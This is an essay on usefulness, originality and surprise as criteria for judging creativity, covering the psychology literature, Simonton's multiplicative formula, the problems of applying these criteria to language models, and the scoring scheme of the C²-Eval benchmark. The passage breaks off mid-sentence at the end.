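# Usefulness, originality and surprise as criteria for the creativity of AI output

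## Where the three criteria come from

Usefulness, originality and surprise are criteria that some researchers use to decide whether an AI model's output, such as a story or a computer program, is creative. The criteria are older than AI models and come from psychology and partly from American patent law. Psychologists have disagreed about how to define creativity since at least the 1950s. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on all three criteria and calls the set a triplet.

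A common sort of test question is to name an unusual use for an empty tin can. One answer is to stand each leg of a food cupboard in a can of water to keep ants from climbing up to the food. An answer is useful if it does what the task requires, and this one does, since most ants will not cross the water. Its originality depends on what other people answer. Most will propose a pencil holder or a plant pot, and this one may appear once in a hundred answers or not at all. Surprise is harder to judge because it depends on what somebody expected. The answer will surprise a person who thinks of a can as something to store things in, but someone who grew up in a house full of ants might find it obvious.

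### The standard definition

Most psychologists define creativity by two criteria and leave out surprise. Morris Stein wrote in 1953 that a creative work is a novel work that some group, at some point in time, accepts as tenable, useful or satisfying. In 1955, Frank Barron wrote that an original response must be uncommon within the group under study and adaptive to reality. MacKinnon used Barron's phrase in the encyclopedia entry *Creativity*, and explained that the product must solve a problem, fit a situation or reach some recognizable goal, even in art, where a painter looks for a fitting expression of an experience. MacKinnon's list has more than three criteria, because it also includes elegance, a change in how people see the world, and the full working-out of the idea.

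The name "standard definition" came much later, in 2012, when Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger published *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. They wrote that creativity requires both originality and effectiveness, and credited Stein with the earliest formulation. The definition was standard in the sense that scholars had relied on it, mostly without comment, since at least the 1950s. Authors still use different terms for the two criteria, such as "novelty" or "uniqueness" for originality and "value", "utility" or "appropriateness" for effectiveness.

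The second criterion is meant to exclude nonsense. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats an example from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, in which 7,363,474 is an original answer to 12 + 12 but not a creative one.

Value is also the more troublesome of the two criteria, because people have to judge it and their judgments change. The same paper takes an example from Robert Weisberg, another psychologist. Vincent van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, but major museums now show his paintings. Jean-Louis Ernest Meissonier won prizes at the Paris Salon year after year and is now mainly of historical interest. If value is part of creativity, van Gogh's paintings seem to have become creative only after his death. Weisberg avoids this problem by dropping value from the definition and calling a product creative if it is new and somebody made it on purpose. That definition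 is too broad, because it includes any new sentence that someone writes deliberately, such as one about thirty-three purple-spotted hedgehogs living in the Tower of London.

Harmful inventions, such as a new instrument of torture, raise a different difficulty. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports a proposal to define value as effectiveness for the intended purpose, whether or not that purpose is good. This definition suits the testing of AI models fairly well, because the prompt usually states the purpose, but it does not resolve the difficulty with van Gogh.

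### How surprise came in

The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued in 1962 that a creative act produces "effective surprise". In a passage that the website The Marginalian (2014) reprints, he wrote that such surprise "need not be rare or infrequent or bizarre", and that it tends to look obvious once it has happened. If he is right, counting how often an answer occurs will not measure surprise, and a judge who already knows the answer is badly placed to score how surprising it is.

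Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, added a condition on the task to the usual criteria of originality and usefulness. Under her 1983 definition, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) quotes in full in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, a response is creative to the extent that it is novel and also appropriate, useful, correct or valuable, and that the task is "heuristic rather than algorithmic". An algorithmic task, like long multiplication, has a known procedure that leads to the answer. A heuristic task has no such procedure, so the person has to find one. The condition doesn't require that anyone be surprised, but Simonton treats it as related to surprise on the ground that algorithmic tasks surprise people far less than heuristic ones do.

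Margaret Boden, who wrote about both human and computer creativity, treats surprise as a separate criterion. *Creativity in a Nutshell* calls people creative when what they think up or make is "new, surprising, and valuable", and distinguishes several ways of being surprising. An idea may simply be unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking although nobody had realized that the style allowed it. Or it may seem impossible because the existing style ruled it out, so that the creator had to change the style. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives Friedrich August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring as an example of such a change, because a ring is impossible if all organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms. Only the first kind of surprise is purely statistical. The 2009 article, however, defines creativity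 by novelty and value, without surprise.

The remaining source is the United States Patent Office, which grants a patent only if an invention is new, useful and non-obvious. The last test means that the invention must not be obvious to someone with "ordinary skill in the art", or ordinary competence in the field. Simonton saw that the three tests corresponded to Boden's criteria and built a definition on them, changing "nonobvious" to the less awkward "surprising". Simonton says that Edward de Bono and E. Paul Torrance had used the patent tests some twenty years before, but few had followed them. Simonton added the step of turning the yes-or-no decision into three quantities and multiplying them.

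In the slides *Defining Creativity*, Simonton (2021) justifies splitting novelty in two by arguing that the word conflates originality and surprise. Suppose an engineer calculates the beams for a bridge on a site that has never had one. The design is useful, and it is new because no identical one exists, but any competent colleague would have reached something close to it by the same calculations. It can score well on two criteria but not on three, because, as Simonton writes in the textbook module *Creativity*, a solution that follows straightforwardly from acquired expertise is not surprising even if it is original. A defender of two criteria could reply that the bridge is not very original either, and that a stricter notion of originality would make a separate surprise criterion unnecessary. Data are needed to determine whether originality and surprise differ in practice.

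Patent law is an imperfect model for the three criteria. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* points out that it sets four tests rather than three, since the invention must also belong to a class that the statute covers: a process, a machine, an article of manufacture or a composition of matter. No one can patent an economic theory, a mathematical method or a poem, however new and clever it is. Still, Boden mentions an AI program of the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip won a patent.

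The four sources also disagree on what the third criterion is. Bruner and Boden treat it as a reaction in somebody's mind, Amabile as a property of the task, and the Patent Office as a finding about what an imaginary competent practitioner would have thought of. The ant moat could surprise most people who hear of it and still be obvious to anyone with ordinary skill in pest control.

### A minority definition

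None of this displaced the two-criterion definition, and the triplet remains a minority extension of it. In 2012 Simonton described the two-criterion definition as by far the most common, and the 2021 slides still include the question of what it would take for fellow researchers to accept the alternative. There are also rival extensions. James Kaufman and Robert Sternberg require ideas to be novel, good and relevant, while Anatoliy Kharkhurin requires novelty, utility, aesthetics and authenticity. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes people as evaluating their ideas for novelty and effectiveness, with no mention of surprise.

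Some AI papers give the impression that the three-part definition is standard. He et al. state that the social sciences "widely" characterize creativity as useful, original and surprising, citing Amabile and Simonton's 2012 paper. But Simonton complains in that paper that most researchers use two criteria, and Amabile's extra condition concerns the task rather than surprise. In their review of earlier work, He et al. also write that creativity typically means being original and useful. Ismayilzada et al. explain that the standard definition has two parts and then call surprise its "widely recognized third dimension", though they do say that they are adopting an extended definition.

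AI researchers differ in which criteria they use. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) defines creativity as a function of newness, value and surprise. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) and the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) use only novelty and value. Both cite Boden's 2004 book *The Creative Mind*, which Ismayilzada and colleagues cite for all three criteria.

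### New to the maker and new in history

Whichever definition a researcher picks, they must specify who an idea has to be new to. Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who, like Shakespeare before her, compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would still credit the girl with imagination, unless an adult had been supplying her with the ideas behind the comparison. An idea that is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it is P-creative, for "psychological". An idea that nobody has had before, so far as anyone knows, is H-creative, for "historical". Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but the reverse does not hold. The ant moat can be P-creative at most, because households in hot countries have long stood cupboard legs in tins of water.

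Historians care about H-creativity. Boden thought that psychologists should study P-creativity, because they want to explain how a mind reaches an idea it did not have before, and that explanation is the same whether or not someone else had the idea earlier. MacKinnon made the same point in terms closer to measurement, saying that the novelty of a product is always relative to a given population of products. For example, an idea may be new to a child even though nearly every child has it.

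The distinction between what is new to the creator and what is new to history is harder to apply to a language model. *Creative Priming* (2026) sets out to study P-creativity, but argues that what is new to a model is getting closer to what is new to humanity as models absorb more of what people have written. This is plausible to a degree, since an idea missing from most of the world's text is probably rare in history too. But a model can produce an idea that was in its training data without copying any particular passage, and an outside researcher who cannot search that data has no good way to tell whether the idea was there. In practice, evaluators tend to compare output with something they can search. *Creative Priming* measures originality as the distance between a response and a reference set of other responses. This set serves as MacKinnon's population of products, and it is much smaller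 than the historical record.

### Person, process and product

People describe Mozart, brainstorming and a chair as creative, so psychologists divide the study of creativity into the person, the process and the product, often with the surroundings as a fourth heading. Mel Rhodes set out such a scheme in 1961, and it became known as the four Ps. Researchers might study the person with a personality questionnaire and the process with an experiment on how insight arises.

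Value, originality and surprise are criteria for judging products. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes this explicit for machines, stating that all three concern external aspects of a creation, so an evaluator needs only the output to apply them. This is a large practical advantage with a language model, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, and it lets an evaluator postpone the question of whether a machine can "really" create.

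Some philosophers think that creativity also depends on how a product was made. Ismayilzada and colleagues relay two examples from Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust make diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes new in form, but nobody calls the crust creative. A person who knocks over some pots of paint may by luck produce a beautiful and original canvas. Gaut concludes that creativity requires an agent who acts intentionally. If he is right, high scores on all three criteria show that an output has the qualities of creative work, but not that anything was creative in producing it.

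Surprise also fits the category "product" less well than the other two criteria do. To judge whether a solution came straight from routine expertise, one has to know something about how its maker arrived at it, or ask whether a typical expert would have arrived at it, as patent law does.

### Two methods that AI evaluations borrow

The tin can question belongs to a type of test that J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist, made famous in the 1960s. In the Alternative Uses Test, also known as the Unusual Uses Task, a person lists as many uses as possible for a common object such as a brick. Guilford meant it to measure divergent thinking, which turns up many possible answers, as opposed to convergent thinking, which closes in on the single right one. Simonton's textbook module gives the four scores:

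- fluency, the number of appropriate uses
- originality, the statistical rarity of those uses
- flexibility, the number of distinct categories they fall into
- elaboration, the amount of detail

Using a brick as a paperweight and putting it in a toilet tank to save water count as two categories. Usefulness is only a minimum requirement, since an inappropriate use earns nothing for fluency, and none of the four scores measures surprise. An evaluation that uses the test to assess all three criteria therefore needs a separate measure of surprise. MacKinnon also objected, when such tests were fairly new, that nobody had clearly shown that their scores predict performance in actual creative work.

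Amabile's consensual assessment technique, from 1982, assesses finished products. Its working definition is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people who know the field, independently agree that it is. Poets, for instance, rate poems without conferring. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, stresses how radical this was, because it removes the need for explicit criteria. The judges only have to agree, even if they can't say why one poem is more creative than another. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A Scattered CAT*, describe the method as a way around the disagreement over definitions and note that some researchers call it the gold standard.

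The choice of judges matters a good deal. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that non-experts often agree poorly with one another, and that even when they agree, their ratings do not correspond to those of experts. Relying on experts raises a question the psychologist Henry Murray asked in the 1950s: who is to judge the judges? Defining an expert as someone who recognizes creative work would be circular, so expertise has to be defined by something else, such as training or a record in the field.

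AI evaluations often use independent judges, as Amabile did, but leave out the rest of her method. For their open-ended tasks, He et al. give a language model a scoring guide that defines usefulness, originality and surprise, and ask it to rate each output on all three. Amabile's judges had no such guide, so their agreement counted as evidence about the product. When all the judges work from the same written definitions, some of their agreement will come from the guide.

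## Simonton's formula and what it assumes about the creator

Simonton has been revising the same formula since 2012. In its later form, the creativity of an idea, c, is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

The three factors in Simonton's formula are originality, usefulness and surprise. Each ranges from 0 to 1, as does the creativity score, c. All three factors describe the idea from the point of view of the person who has it, which makes the formula hard to apply to a language model.

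### The three terms

The letter p stands for an idea's initial probability, meaning how readily it comes to mind. In Simonton (2021), *Scientific Creativity*, p is 1 for an idea that comes first and instantly, and 0 for one that does not come at all in the first session of work. Originality is 1 − p, so an idea that comes first and instantly has an originality of 0.

The idea's final utility, u, is how well it works in its finished form. It can be scored as the share of requirements the idea meets. Thomas Edison, for example, needed a lamp filament that satisfied several specifications, and a filament that glowed well but soon burned out met only some of them. In many laboratory puzzles a solution either works or doesn't, so u is 1 or 0.

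The last variable, v, is how much the person knew about that utility before producing the idea, and surprise is 1 − v. The value of v is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge, whether from experience or logic.

A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier illustrates the terms. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and the task is to tie them together. One solution is to tie an extension cord to the first string and carry it over to the second. Another is to tie pliers to one string, swing it as a pendulum and catch it. Both solutions work, so u is 1 for each. But the extension cord comes to mind easily and will obviously work, while people usually needed a hint from the experimenter to think of the pendulum. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) treats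 the extension cord as routine and the pendulum as creative.

The 2021 article works through an example with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5. The idea was unlikely to come up, it meets most of the requirements, and its creator had a hunch that it would work:

c = (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.32

That score seems low for a rather good idea. The hunch largely explains it, because the same idea would score 0.64 with v at 0. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives a stronger example, with p = 0.1 and u = 0.9, that still scores only 0.41. An idea that starts from a hunch of 0.5 cannot score above 0.5.

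A perpetual motion machine scores zero because u is 0 and the score is a product, even if the design is ingenious (p = 0.1) and its inventor has no inkling that it can't work (v = 0). If the inventor knows that it can't work and builds it as a practical joke, v is 1, which would make the score zero even if u were not.

### How the meaning of surprise changed

Simonton's 2012 version of the formula was C = N × U × S, where N is novelty, U is utility and S is surprise. Each factor could be rated subjectively by the creator or objectively by outsiders such as patent examiners, journal editors and juries. The more an idea owed to ordinary expertise, the lower its surprise, as in the bridge example. Simonton introduced p, u and v only near the end of the paper, where v was the creator's initial expectation that the idea would prove acceptable.

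In 2013 Simonton replaced novelty with originality and redefined v as prior knowledge of the idea's utility, whether high or low. The new definition of v matters for ideas that fail. Suppose a chemist is sure, correctly, that a reaction won't work. Under the 2012 wording, v is the chemist's expectation of success, which is 0, so surprise is 1, even though nobody is surprised when the reaction fails. Under the 2013 wording, v is 1 because the chemist knows the utility perfectly, so surprise is 0.

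The new wording also has an odd result, because surprise is now at its maximum when someone has no idea whether a thing will work. That person might put the chances at about half, which is 0.5 as an expectation but 0 as knowledge. Surprise in the later formula therefore measures how much the person still had to find out.

In the later papers, also, only the creator's own values count. Simonton's best illustration is the Pelton water wheel, which solved a practical problem in Californian gold mining in the 1870s. Hesse and Pelton came up with it independently. Hesse adapted it from an earlier invention, thought it more or less obvious and did not bother to apply for a patent. Pelton thought of it after an accident with splashing water, and patented it. The wheels were identical, and Simonton takes them to be equally original and useful, so Pelton's was the more creative only because v differs.

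Nobody could work out those two scores by inspecting the wheels. The example also departs from the patent test, under which an inventor's own surprise is not evidence that the invention was non-obvious.

### Eight types of idea

If p, u and v are each close to 0 or 1, there are eight combinations, and Simonton names each one. Simonton (2017) introduces them in the slides *Creativity, Automaticity, Irrationality, Fortuity, Fantasy, and Other Contingencies* with the example of a commuter whose road has washed out. The table fills in that example with made-up detours.

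| p | u | v | Type | What the commuter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Explicit expertise | Takes the usual detour, which works as always |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Implicit expertise | Never considers a lane known to be a dead end |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Irrational perseveration | Drives up to the washed-out stretch every morning, knowing that it is closed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Irrational suppression | Knows that the bus would work, but dislikes buses and doesn't think of it |
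| 1 | 1 | 0 | Lucky guess | Turns at once onto an unknown road, which happens to go through |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Problem finding | Turns at once onto a promising road and finds it flooded too |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Mind wandering or tinkering | Idly tries a farm track, which leads nowhere |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Creative idea | Idly tries a farm track, which comes out beyond the damage |

Simonton defines rational behavior by the rule that someone who already knows how useful an idea is should be likely to produce it if it is useful and unlikely to if it isn't. The two irrational types break this rule. When v is close to 0, the person has almost no such knowledge, so no combination of probability and utility breaks the rule.

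Only the last type scores close to 1, though some of the others can lead to it. A scientist whose firm prediction fails learns where the accepted theory no longer holds. Tinkerers mostly produce useless results, but because they don't know what will be useful, they don't rule out anything useful before trying it.

### Whether the third criterion is needed

Simonton's main argument for v is that the eight types collapse to four without it. Explicit expertise merges with the lucky guess, implicit expertise with mind wandering, and irrational perseveration with problem finding. Worst of all, as Simonton stressed in a 2018 paper on defining what is not creative, a creative idea becomes indistinguishable from irrational suppression. Both are useful and unlikely to come up, and only v distinguishes a person who didn't know the idea's value from one who knew it and held back.

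Counting the types proves little, because removing any one of three yes-or-no variables turns eight combinations into four, and adding a fourth variable, such as whether the person meant to produce the idea, would make sixteen. Most of the mergers also don't affect the creativity score. Without v, the formula is (1 − p) × u, and six of the eight types still score zero because they are either obvious first thoughts or useless. The argument therefore depends entirely on irrational suppression, the only type whose score changes, from 0 with v to 1 without it.

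A commuter who finally takes the bus has not been creative. Someone who defends only two criteria, usefulness and originality, can explain this without mentioning surprise, because the commuter already knew about the bus and so the idea was not new. But Simonton measures originality by how unlikely an idea is to come to mind, so an old idea can still count as original.

A better case for v is a method that is slow but sure. Simonton suggests that an idea that takes an hour or two of intense work has a p of around 0.5. If somebody spends two hours on a long calculation by a method that cannot fail, including v lowers the answer's creativity score from 0.5 to 0, which is clearly right. Simonton's own example of a sure method is the quadratic formula. The solutions of x² + 4x + 5 = 0 may look exotic because they involve imaginary numbers, but they shouldn't surprise anyone who knows the formula.

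The 2012 paper also makes a weaker argument, from physics. The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain why the Michelson-Morley experiment found nothing, and their equations are equivalent. Simonton infers that they are equally novel and useful, so only surprise can explain why Einstein's theory is more creative. But Einstein did without the ether, the medium that light waves were supposed to travel through, while the contraction hypothesis kept it, so the two theories are not obviously equal in novelty.

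Simonton wanted the formula for his defense of a theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960. Campbell argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention: people produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them and keep the ones that do. Simonton has been the theory's most prominent defender in psychology. If surprise is part of the definition of creativity, the theory follows almost automatically, because a creative idea is then one whose usefulness its creator did not know and had to test. Critics could fairly suspect that Simonton included v to produce this result. He anticipated this suspicion in 2013 and showed that the main conclusion holds without v: creative ideas are still the opposite of "sighted" ones, which come to mind because the person knows that they will work. This answers the suspicion, but it also means that the theory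 gives no strong reason to include surprise as a third criterion.

### Why the factors are multiplied

Simonton multiplies the criteria so that each is necessary. If he added them instead, a reinvented wheel would score high for its usefulness alone, and an airplane made of cinder blocks would score high for its originality alone. The perpetual motion machine would average 0.63, not far below the 0.70 of the working idea with the hunch.

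This shows that a zero on any criterion should produce a zero overall. Multiplying the three numbers does this, but so does taking the lowest, which would give the idea with the hunch 0.5 instead of 0.32. Multiplication also assumes that halving any one factor should halve the overall score, and Simonton does not argue for that separately.

Multiplication also needs scales with a true zero, as the 2012 paper acknowledges. The 2021 article says that ratings and rankings convert easily to a scale from 0 to 1, but the conversion can change which idea scores higher. Suppose judges rate one idea 1, 5 and 5 out of 5, and another 2, 3 and 4. If we multiply these ratings, the first idea scores higher, by 25 to 24. If we first subtract 1 from each rating so that the lowest possible rating is 0, the first idea scores 0 and the second scores 6. Someone therefore has to decide whether a rating of 1 means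 "hardly any" or "none".

Because Simonton's formula multiplies its three factors, highly creative ideas must be rare. If the factors are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, only about 3% of ideas score above 0.5, and about 2 in 10,000 score above 0.9. If the formula averaged the factors instead, half of all ideas would score above 0.5. Simonton simulated 10,000 ideas and plotted their creativity against their sightedness. The highly sighted ideas all had low creativity. The blind ideas ranged from the least creative to the most, so someone has to test them to find the creative ones.

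Simonton finds the alternative, a bell curve with as many highly creative ideas as uncreative ones, implausible. The 2013 paper cites Michael Faraday, who thought that less than a tenth of a scientist's suggestions and hopes come to anything even in the most successful cases, and the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that at most a hundredth remain on record. These remarks fit the formula, but they would also fit any account in which good ideas are rare. The formula's arithmetic makes highly creative ideas rare, but exactly how rare depends on whether the factors are independent. If the least obvious ideas also tend to be the most surprising, high scores will be somewhat less rare.

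### Separating surprise from originality

An obvious objection to including both 1 − p and 1 − v is that anything improbable is surprising. Simonton's answer draws on the philosopher Shogenji (2021), who in *Probability and proximity in surprise* proposes explaining surprise in terms of closeness to the truth instead of low probability. Simonton gives the example of a random number generator. If it produces 5446322662, nobody is surprised. If it produces 9999999999, people suspect a bug or a hacker, although each sequence has the same probability of one in ten billion. On Simonton's reading of Shogenji, an improbable event does not surprise us if it is close to what we expected. The first sequence fits our beliefs about the generator, while the second makes us revise them.

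This shows that improbability and surprise are different, but not that 1 − v measures surprise. The variable v is about usefulness, and the digits are not useful. The row of nines also surprises us because it seems to contradict a belief we held. Someone who knew nothing about the machine would have no belief to revise, yet Simonton's formula gives complete ignorance the maximum score for surprise.

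A reformulation by Tsao, Ting and Johnson in 2019 deals with this problem. Simonton calls it far more mathematically sophisticated than the original. In place of the single number v it has two estimates of how useful an idea is, one from before anybody has tried it and one from after. Each consists of a best guess and a margin of uncertainty, which are the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. Surprise is the change in the best guess, relative to how uncertain the first one was:

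surprise = |later guess − earlier guess| ÷ (√2 × earlier uncertainty)

Suppose two engineers each guess that a new alloy will have a usefulness of 0.3, and tests then put it at 0.8. The surprise is about 3.5 for the engineer whose uncertainty was 0.1 and about 0.9 for the one whose uncertainty was 0.4. The engineer who was confident and wrong is therefore four times as surprised as the one who hardly knew what to expect, which seems right. Simonton's v can't distinguish the two cases, because neither engineer knew how useful the alloy was.

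Tsao, Ting and Johnson define creativity as utility multiplied by learning, where learning combines surprise with whatever else the person learns when their uncertainty shrinks. Surprise is squared, while the reduction in uncertainty enters mainly as a logarithm, so changing someone's mind counts for much more than confirming their opinion. The initial probability p is no longer a separate factor, and an unlikely idea matters only because it is more likely to teach somebody something. The most careful development of the three-criterion formula therefore has two main factors, though they are not the two in the standard definition.

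### Definitions with fewer criteria

Other psychologists have tried to repair the standard definition without adding surprise, and Abraham (2023) reviews several of these attempts in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*. Giovanni Corazza proposes that the definition refer to "potential originality". This makes it less rigid and suits a process that is still under way, so an attempt can count as creative before anyone has settled how original it is.

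Weisberg proposes dropping value as a criterion, because judgments of value change, and requiring only intentional novelty. Abraham has two doubts about this. The first is that a definition requiring only originality would include rare responses that come from ignorance, randomness or delusion, which early researchers warned about. The second is that requiring intention might exclude these responses, but only if Weisberg explains whether the intention has to be conscious. Artists often say that their best ideas do not come consciously. Tchaikovsky wrote that the germ of a composition comes "suddenly and unexpectedly" and takes root if the soil is ready.

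Abraham defines a creative idea as one that is novel and satisfying. "Satisfying", a word Stein had already used, suits the arts better than "useful" and applies to makers as well as audiences. Abraham gives the example of inventing a cocktail with anchovies. The inventor's mental process is the same whether the drink pleases nobody else or ends up on menus around the world.

In a typical psychology study of creativity, researchers give people a divergent thinking test, have outside judges rate the answers, and then draw conclusions about the minds that produced them. Nobody asks the participants whether they found their own ideas creative. Abraham calls this a fundamental error that puts much of the published research on the creative process in doubt. She objects only to treating outside ratings as evidence about the creator's experience, not to the ratings themselves.

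In a published review of Abraham's paper, Simonton agrees that personal and outside judgments need to be kept apart, and more or less accepts "satisfying" because economists already use "utility" for a person's total satisfaction with an outcome. But Simonton insists on the third criterion, surprise. Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon and moons around Jupiter, for example, undermined the astronomy and cosmology of the time as well as adding to what people knew about the sky.

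The review also answers the complaint that value is unstable. In Simonton's formula, u is the creator's own assessment when the idea goes into the finished product and "all decisions are final." By this measure, van Gogh's paintings were as creative in 1890 as they are now, if he was content with them. However, the score no longer measures whether the paintings are any good to anyone else, and a painter who is easily pleased will score higher than a self-critical one.

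I would not say that either side has refuted the other.

Abraham wants a definition that fits both makers and audiences, while Simonton wants one that explains how a person gets beyond what they already know. Surprise matters much more for Simonton's purpose.

### When the producer is a language model

In one respect p is easier to find for a language model than for a person, because a model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But this number can't be used as p without adjustment, because it is tiny for any long text. If each word in a 100-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. Every long text, even one full of clichés, would then have an originality of almost exactly 1.

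A more sensible approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often an idea comes up, however it is worded. If the ant moat appears in 3 answers out of 100, p is 0.03. But this figure describes the model only with that prompt and the amount of randomness the user allowed.

The prior knowledge v is harder to measure. An evaluator could ask a model how likely its program is to pass a test, and then run the test, but the model's stated confidence may have little to do with whatever led it to write the program. The value of v can also change before the user sees the answer. Many models work through a problem at length first, trying out ideas and dropping the ones that fail. For an idea that survives, v may be close to 0 when it first appears and close to 1 by the time the model answers. The same is true of a scientist who checks a result before publishing, but a scientist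 can at least say when the idea came and whether it was a surprise.

Evaluations of AI models mostly avoid these difficulties by having a judge assess the output. The 2012 paper, which He and colleagues cite, permits this because it allows objective values for all three criteria. The later formula rules it out because it describes ideas in a creator's head, and Simonton now regards his earlier extension of the theory from thoughts to whole products as misleading. An outside judge's score may still be worth having, but its surprise term refers to the judge's expectations rather than the creator's.

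Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, call a product B-novel if it is new to such a judge, the beholder, whether or not it is new to its producer or to history. They apply Boden's three criteria to language models and find the output plainly valuable. It can also be novel, since a model can write text that was not in its training data, but it will usually stay close to what people have written before. Surprise is the weakest point, because developers train models to continue text in the most likely way. A poem about a mathematical theory may delight a reader, but the surprising part, putting mathematics into verse, was the user's idea. They conclude that these models can combine familiar ideas and perhaps explore an existing style, but cannot transform one.

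The argument from training was never conclusive, because human writing includes rare and brilliant passages, and a model that imitated all of it faithfully would produce such passages about as often as people do. Franceschelli and Musolesi make a stronger point, that later training on human preferences makes output less diverse, but their description of training is out of date. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding whatever works even if no person has written anything like it. This method is close to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention.

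Their other argument does not depend on the state of the technology. They distinguish the easy problems of machine creativity, which better training might solve, from the hard problem of whether the machine intends what it does and is aware of doing it. They draw on Gaut, who requires creative work to show "flair", meaning purpose, understanding, judgment and the ability to evaluate. By that standard, creative products alone would not make a model creative. They also write that no model could evaluate its own responses in the relevant sense, since a model that ranks or corrects its text is only predicting the most likely revision. That claim is hard to test because any improvement in a model's self-correction could be described the same way.

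Runco, who co-wrote the standard definition, published an update to it in 2023 to take account of AI. The update's title refers to "the Artificial Creativity of AI", a term that separates AI's creativity from human creativity. Originality and effectiveness alone cannot justify this distinction, because a program's output can have both. Justifying it requires a criterion that goes beyond the product, such as intention or experience.

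Simonton's formula gives this position little support. It has no term for intention, and accidents get the highest scores. Alexander Fleming returned from a vacation to find that a mold had contaminated one of his cultures and was killing the bacteria. He had not planned the experiment and had no reason to expect anything useful from it, so p and v were both 0. Fleming's contribution was to notice what the mold was doing. Simonton says most bacteriologists of the time would have just sterilized the dish.

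Often something or someone other than the language model identifies which of its outputs are useful. A model may write a thousand programs while a separate test picks out the one that works, or a user may read twenty stories and keep the best. The chosen output is then useful partly because of the selection, and a score for that output doesn't show who or what selected it.

Whether the output alone is enough therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is enough for choosing the better of two programs, but not for deciding whether a model found a solution or remembered it. A model that recalls an ingenious program from its training data and another that works it out by trial and error are in the position of Hesse and Pelton. A judge who sees only the two identical programs has to give them the same mark.

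## C²-Eval, a benchmark that scores AI models on the triplet

C²-Eval is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, that He and colleagues published in October 2025. Its name refers to two kinds of creativity, convergent and divergent. On each task, a model gets separate scores from 0 to 100 for usefulness, originality and surprise, and its creativity score is meant to be their average. He and colleagues tested 13 models on text and ten on images, with three models in both groups.

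### The tasks

On a convergent task, a program can check whether an answer is right. C²-Eval takes three sets of such tasks from existing benchmarks. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass, and OK-VQA has questions about photographs that require some outside knowledge to answer.

The divergent tasks have no single right answer. WritingPrompts supplies opening situations for short stories. In one, someone has just discovered the secret of immortality when Death appears, hands over a business card and offers them a job for when they get tired of living. MacGyver poses practical problems with awkward tools. In one, a puppy has chewed up a pillow, and the model has to clean up the feathers with a yoga ball, a fan, a broom with a broken handle, a lint roller and tape too weak to pick up feathers. The remaining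 set comes from *Creation-MMBench*, a benchmark with 765 test cases across 51 kinds of image-based task. C²-Eval uses its story tasks, in which the model sees a series of pictures and continues the plot.

Both image tasks ask for text about images. No model has to produce a picture, so the results don't apply to image generators.

Trivia questions are an odd choice for a creativity test. Someone who knows the capital of Australia is remembering a fact, which Simonton would call explicit expertise and score zero. In the C²-Eval paper, He et al. define surprise as non-obviousness beyond what "conventional, algorithmic derivations" could achieve, and recalling a fact hardly meets that definition. The MacGyver problems, which resemble Maier's two-string puzzle, are much closer to what psychologists have in mind.

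### How C²-Eval scores right and wrong answers

On a convergent task the model answers the same question several times. If it gives n answers, the scores are

U = number of correct answers ÷ n

O = number of clusters among the correct answers

S = 1 − average confidence in the correct answers

To form the clusters, a program turns each correct answer into an embedding and groups two answers together if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and identical texts score 1. To measure surprise, the model outputs, after each answer, a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer is correct.

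Suppose the question is to name a country that borders both France and Germany, and a model gives these five answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Cluster | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | yes | A | 0.95 |
| Belgium | yes | B | 0.90 |
| Switzerland | yes | A | 0.95 |
| Luxembourg | yes | C | 0.60 |
| Austria | no | none | 0.80 |

Four of the five answers are correct, so U = 0.8. The correct answers form three clusters, assuming that the similarity between different country names is below the threshold, so O = 3. The average confidence in the four correct answers is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = 0.85, so S = 0.15. The 0.80 for Austria doesn't count because that answer is wrong.

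He and colleagues then convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Usefulness becomes 80 and surprise becomes 15, but the originality score of three clusters has no obvious equivalent. The paper does not explain the conversion or give the number of answers per question. If 100 means five clusters, the most that five answers can produce, originality is 60 and creativity is 52. If 100 instead means the highest count any model reached, and that count was three, originality is 100 and creativity is 65.

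The formula for surprise has a strange result when a model gets every answer wrong. In full, the average confidence is

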